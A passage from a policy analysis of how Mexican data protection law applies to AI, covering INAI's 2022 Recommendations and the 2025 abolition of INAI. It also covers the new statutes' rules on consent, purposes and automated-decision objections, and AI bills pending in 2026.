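The objection is strongest on consent, which could be tacit for most ordinary data. UNESCO observes that no specific obligation existed to make consent meaningful, that is, conscious, informed and given with real alternatives. Sánchez Díaz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial generativa y los retos en la protección de los datos*, an article from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, argues that processing people's data with generative AI should require their express consent. INAI could have recommended the same,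 but a company that relied on tacit consent for non-sensitive data would still have complied with the law.

ECIJA's case is weaker on responsibility for breaches. The firm argues that responsibility becomes uncertain when humans do not directly operate the servers and databases. The accountability principle already resolves most of this uncertainty, because a company remains the controller when its database runs automatically. Responsibility is harder to assign when a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. If the model's supplier also uses the conversations for its own training, it becomes a controller for that use because it has decided on a purpose of its own. Guidance can explain this, and the companies can settle many of the details by contract, without a new statute.

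Mexico had more law on discrimination than ECIJA's article suggests. UNESCO points to the constitution and to a federal anti-discrimination law, whose principles also apply to AI. But discrimination by a model is hard to prove, because a rejected job applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the model rejects women more often than men. A legal duty to test for such differences would have helped more than another general prohibition.

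ECIJA wanted AI platforms to let users exercise their rights by giving instructions directly, which the platforms would carry out immediately. People already had the ARCO rights, but it was unclear how well these worked with a generative model. If a chatbot gives a false date of birth for someone, the principle of quality and the right of rectification both seem to apply. A company can easily correct the date in a customer database, but it has no similarly easy way to find and change it inside a trained model. Restating the right would not solve this technical problem, though legislators could require a filter on the output or set a deadline for a response.

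Compensation was another weak point. People could claim damages for violations of their rights, but UNESCO notes that they had to prove the misuse themselves, which discouraged claims. The burden is especially heavy with generative AI, because usually only the developer knows what was in the training data. INAI could not shift this burden through a recommendation.

Sánchez Díaz accepts that the eight principles bind everyone who processes personal data in the private sector, but concludes that generative AI is making the law obsolete. The article uses the example of Emu, an image generator that Meta trained on 1.1 billion photographs from Facebook and Instagram, to argue against leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. Someone who posts a holiday photograph for friends may not expect it to train an image generator. But the example also supports the view that existing law covers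 such cases, because the principle of purpose limitation already required a company to keep to the uses in its privacy notice. A more specific rule would make a violation easier to establish, but an authority would still have to investigate.

Rivera Vélez combines the two approaches, applying the existing rules to AI and also making recommendations for specialised laws. INAI had similarly told organisations in 2022 that the current statutes covered AI, and its commissioners had later said that those statutes needed an update. The two positions are compatible because a law can apply to a technology and still give people too little protection from it.

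### Compliance that outsiders could not check

The Mexican digital rights group R3D argued that authorities in security, state surveillance, taxation and finance disclose too little for anyone to know whether they meet their existing legal obligations, a problem that neither side of this debate addresses. Outsiders would need to know what data a system uses, how and why it uses them, and what safeguards apply. R3D was particularly concerned about predictive systems that security and defence authorities use for crime prevention, intelligence and military operations.

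The checklist could not solve this, since organisations filled it in themselves. A police force might answer "yes" to every question without the people in its database learning that the system existed. Freedom-of-information requests were a partial remedy. UNESCO suggests that people could use Mexico's transparency law to ask public bodies about the aims, training data, algorithms and results of their AI systems. However, authorities may withhold information on grounds such as national security, so these requests are least reliable for the systems that worried R3D most. They also do not cover most private companies.

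Compliance with the ordinary rules was already doubtful. A 2022 INAI evaluation of public bodies' compliance with their data protection law, cited by UNESCO, found that about 30% of those examined met their transparency obligations. The figure is not specific to AI, but a ministry that neglected its basic duties was unlikely to work through a voluntary checklist as well.

There is little evidence that anyone used the Recommendations. UNESCO, which drew on contributions from more than 250 people and organisations, lists them among INAI's privacy instruments but describes no use or effect. In their notes, Basham, Guzmán Rodríguez and ECIJA name no organisation that had adopted the checklist and no case in which INAI had reduced a penalty because a company followed the advice. Companies may well have used the checklist privately. INAI did not require them to report their answers, and a self-assessment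 leaves no public trace unless someone publishes it or an investigator asks for it.

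## The recommendations after INAI was abolished in 2025

Mexico abolished INAI in two steps. A constitutional reform of 20 December 2024 deleted the provisions that had made the institute autonomous and gave Congress ninety days to change the laws that depended on them (Diario Oficial de la Federación, *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones*, 2024). The bill for a new private-sector data protection law reached the Senate on 20 February 2025, according to AMDA (2025), the association of Mexican car dealers. The new laws appeared in the official gazette on 20 March and took effect the next day, when INAI ceased to exist.

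The federal Anti-Corruption and Good Government Ministry took over INAI's data protection work, along with its files and computer systems. A separate body, Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), became responsible for access to public information. On 12 May 2025 the minister presented two new units to handle transparency requests and personal data, according to the MVS news page *Advierte Anticorrupción por riesgo en el uso de datos personales*.

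### The standing of the document

Congress neither withdrew nor renewed the Recommendations. The March decree, whose transitional articles appear at the end of the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Federal de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de los Particulares* (2025), repealed the old data protection and transparency laws and one inspection programme, but it does not mention INAI's guidance. The constitutional reform had provided that INAI's earlier legal acts would keep their full effect. That provision matters for fines and rulings but changes little for the Recommendations, which were non-binding and had almost no legal effect.

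The recommendations' one effect, a possible reduction in a company's penalty after a security breach, is now uncertain. The decree did not repeal the 2011 regulation that allowed the reduction. It gave the president ninety days to adapt existing regulations, and provided that references to INAI in other rules now mean whichever body took over the relevant function. A company could argue that INAI's advice still counts because the ministry inherited INAI's role. The ministry could reply that the regulation now refers only to the ministry's own recommendations. A company would be unwise to rely on a reduction, because the new law's list of factors for setting a penalty, such as intent, repeat offences and the company's finances, does not include following official guidance.

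The Recommendations are more clearly useful in data protection proceedings that began before 21 March 2025, which continue before the ministry under the rules in force when they started. INAI's text is the supervising authority's own explanation of the law at that time.

INAI published the document on its website, and Basham linked to that copy in its client note. It is unclear whether the ministry has kept the file online. The OECD's policy database still lists the document in a newer entry, *Recomendaciones para el tratamiento de datos personales*. Organisations that cannot obtain the original have to work from the published descriptions.

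The new law lets the ministry interpret the statute and issue criteria and recommendations, so the ministry could reissue INAI's advice. It is not known to have adopted, replaced or cited INAI's text. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Mexican chapter is by lawyers at White & Case, names the Chapultepec Principles as the closest domestic reference for AI governance in companies. Two other federal agencies issued those principles in January 2026.

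### What still matches the law

AMDA told its members that the 2025 private-sector law keeps the principles, duties and obligations of the 2010 law. That is broadly right. The eight principles are the same, and INAI's questions about applicable rules, necessary data, accuracy and risk still make sense. But some details that matter for AI have changed.

The law still accepts tacit **consent** except for financial and sensitive data. It now defines consent as free, specific and informed, which partly answers the law firm ECIJA's 2023 call for legislation on specific and informed consent. Tacit consent seems hard to reconcile with that definition, because it treats silence as consent when someone has merely had the chance to read a notice. Legitimate interest is still not among the exceptions to consent, but one exception is now wider. A company may process data without consent to exercise a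 right arising from its relationship with the person, as well as to fulfil an obligation.

The exception for publicly accessible sources has narrowed. It used to include web pages open to general consultation, but under the 2025 private-sector law it covers only databases, systems or files that a legal provision opens to the public. An official register could qualify, but a personal blog probably does not, because no law requires it to be open. A developer who collects Mexican blogs to train a model would therefore need consent or another exception. Chambers notes that Mexico has no specific rules on web scraping, so whether it is lawful depends on these general provisions.

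The rule on **purposes** is also stricter, which makes INAI's advice to list every purpose in the privacy notice more important. Article 11 of the new law drops the allowance for compatible or analogous purposes and requires new consent for any purpose that differs from those in the notice. The lender that wanted to train a model on its customer-service calls could no longer use its weakest but most convenient argument, that training is compatible with or analogous to the purposes in its notice.

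INAI's advice on privacy notices remains useful, but a notice written in 2022 may need revision. The new law requires companies to list the data they will process, identify any sensitive data and separate the purposes that need consent from those that don't. It does not require them to mention AI or automated decisions. The duty to disclose decisions made without human assessment comes from the 2011 regulation, which presumably still applies where it does not conflict with the new law. A careful company would disclose these decisions in its notice anyway, because people can't easily object to a process they don't know about.

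The greatest improvement for companies' customers is that Article 26 of the private-sector law lets them object to automated processing that evaluates them without human intervention. People previously had this right only against public bodies, and the conditions for using it against companies are almost the same. Companies can refuse if they need the processing to meet a legal obligation, as a bank might for a money-laundering check.

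The published descriptions of the Recommendations include no measure for handling such objections, so an organisation that still uses the checklist should add one. The new right lets a person stop the processing but does not entitle them to an explanation, a human reviewer or a new decision. A rejected loan applicant who objects might end up with no assessment. The law also does not specify how much human involvement exempts a decision from the article, so a bank could have an employee approve each score in a few seconds and claim that a human had intervened.

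The new public-sector law, in the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2025), has a similar article. It uses "and" to join the general ground for objecting, that the processing would cause harm, to the ground on automated processing, whereas the private-sector law uses "or". Read literally, the public-sector text requires people to show both, although an authority could reasonably treat them as alternatives.

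The rules on **impact assessments** have hardly changed, and the public-sector law keeps the same three conditions and the same exceptions. Public bodies now file the assessment with the ministry or another competent oversight authority, which also decides what it must contain. Companies still have no duty to carry one out. The private-sector law lets the ministry prepare privacy impact studies before a new kind of processing begins, but this creates no obligation for developers. Chambers nevertheless advises companies to document a data protection assessment before they deploy any AI system that processes personal data.

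Organisations should also reread anything that depends on the difference between a controller and a processor. The new private-sector law now applies the term "controller" to any private person who processes personal data, not only to the party that decides on the processing, but it keeps the old definition of a processor. A firm that runs a chatbot for a shop therefore fits both definitions. The old distinction probably survives, since a separate definition of processor would otherwise serve no purpose, but the shop and the firm would do well to settle their roles by contract.

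### A ministry in place of an autonomous institute

Legal60's commentary *Disappearance Of The National Institute For Transparency, Access To Information* points out that the ministry has neither constitutional autonomy nor a collegiate structure. INAI's commissioners decided by vote and were not part of the government, whereas the ministry has a single head who sits in the president's cabinet.

This matters more when the government runs the system than when a customer complains about a private bank. According to Chambers, the tax authority's 2024 plan described machine-learning models that classify high-risk taxpayers. If the authority rejected a taxpayer's objection to that classification, the taxpayer would now have to appeal to another part of the same federal government. Since July 2025, a law on public-security intelligence has also provided for a central platform run by the National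 Intelligence Centre. Systems of this kind worried the digital rights group R3D, and an independent supervisor would be most useful there.

The reform also removed INAI's power to challenge laws before the Supreme Court. In 2022, after such a challenge, the court ruled against a national register that would have collected biometric data from all mobile phone users. Other bodies can still bring a case, but none has data protection as its main task.

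The government defends the abolition mainly on grounds of cost and duplication. The constitution now requires public bodies to follow "republican austerity" and eliminate duplicate functions and structures. Under the reform, ministries should absorb bodies whose work they can do, and the savings go to a public pension fund. Peña's (2025) study of the reform, *Cambio constitucional, órganos garantes y acceso a la información*, includes the "golden bureaucracy", a hostile label for highly paid officials, in its background. The Cámara de Diputados (2025) presented the new laws as a way to bring the rules on transparency and data protection into line with the constitution.

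Supporters of the change can also point to safeguards. The constitution still requires these rights to be protected independently and impartially. The ministry shares oversight with the National Electoral Institute, which now handles data protection by political parties, and with internal control bodies, which have a role in other parts of the state. People can challenge the ministry's decisions before specialised judges through an *amparo*, a constitutional lawsuit. Supporters can also cite INAI's paralysis in 2023, when it lacked a quorum, because a ministry with one head does not need one.

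These are good arguments about efficiency, but they do not address the objection about independence. Even if the constitution requires an official to be impartial, the official still faces the pressure of working for the government under investigation. Internal control bodies have a similar problem, because they belong to the institutions they supervise. Court review helps only people who have the time and money for a lawsuit, and the March decree suspended the deadlines in pending *amparo* cases on data protection for 180 days while the judiciary set up specialised courts. The ministry was also untested on AI as of May 2026, when Chambers had identified no notable enforcement action against an AI system.

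### AI and personal data in 2026

Mexico still had no AI-specific law on 21 May 2026, according to Chambers. The two data protection statutes therefore remained the main source of the obligations that INAI had described in 2022. The clearest new rules came from a federal court, which issued two binding precedents in January 2026 on the use of AI in judicial proceedings. They require personal data protection, transparency, explainability and human supervision, and judges must disclose their use of AI. The court drew on European Union and UNESCO texts. Its standards apply to courts and do not cover decisions such as a lender's use of a model to reject an applicant.

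The Chapultepec Principles, which the science ministry and the federal digital agency issued in the same month, cover more kinds of AI but are only advisory. They advise against automating decisions that nobody can explain, and call for an identifiable person to be responsible for every AI-assisted decision. This goes further than the 2025 statutes. The principles also treat data as a public good, with safeguards for privacy. For personal data, this is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, because a public benefit does not by itself make a hospital record available for other uses.

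Legislators have proposed about 200 AI initiatives in recent years, and around 70 are still pending, according to an estimate by the constitutional scholar Pedro Salazar cited by Chambers. As of April 2026, Salazar considered that only one had advanced significantly, a bill to protect voice actors against unauthorised AI use of their voices. Both houses of Congress approved it that month. Although a voice can be personal data, the bill protects voices through copyright and labour law.

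A Senate bill from December 2025 deals with personal data more directly. Guerra Mena (2025), in *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley*, proposed a general law on AI in the public and private sectors, with these data protection principles among others:

- AI systems that use personal data must have protocols stating who can access them and under what conditions.
- Organisations must test and document their data and processes, including those of systems they buy from others.
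- People who interact with AI systems must be able to object to decisions by the systems or the people who run them, and obtain compensation where appropriate.
- Humans must continue to take the final decisions.

The requirement to test and document data would create a legal duty similar to the periodic reviews INAI asked about. The right to object would go beyond the 2025 laws by adding compensation and covering decisions in which a human took part. But its wording leaves a gap, because a job applicant may never "interact" with the model that ranks applications. In the explanatory statement, Guerra Mena takes a definition of AI from the European Union's AI Act and does not mention the Recommendations, so the overlap with INAI's advice more likely comes from common international principles.

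Another pending bill, a national law on the use of AI, would adopt privacy by design and transparency as guiding principles and sort systems into three risk levels. A proposed constitutional amendment would give Congress express power to legislate on AI and 180 days to pass a general law. In April 2026 the Senate's AI commission announced that it was preparing its own bill and a national strategy, but it had published no text by 21 May.
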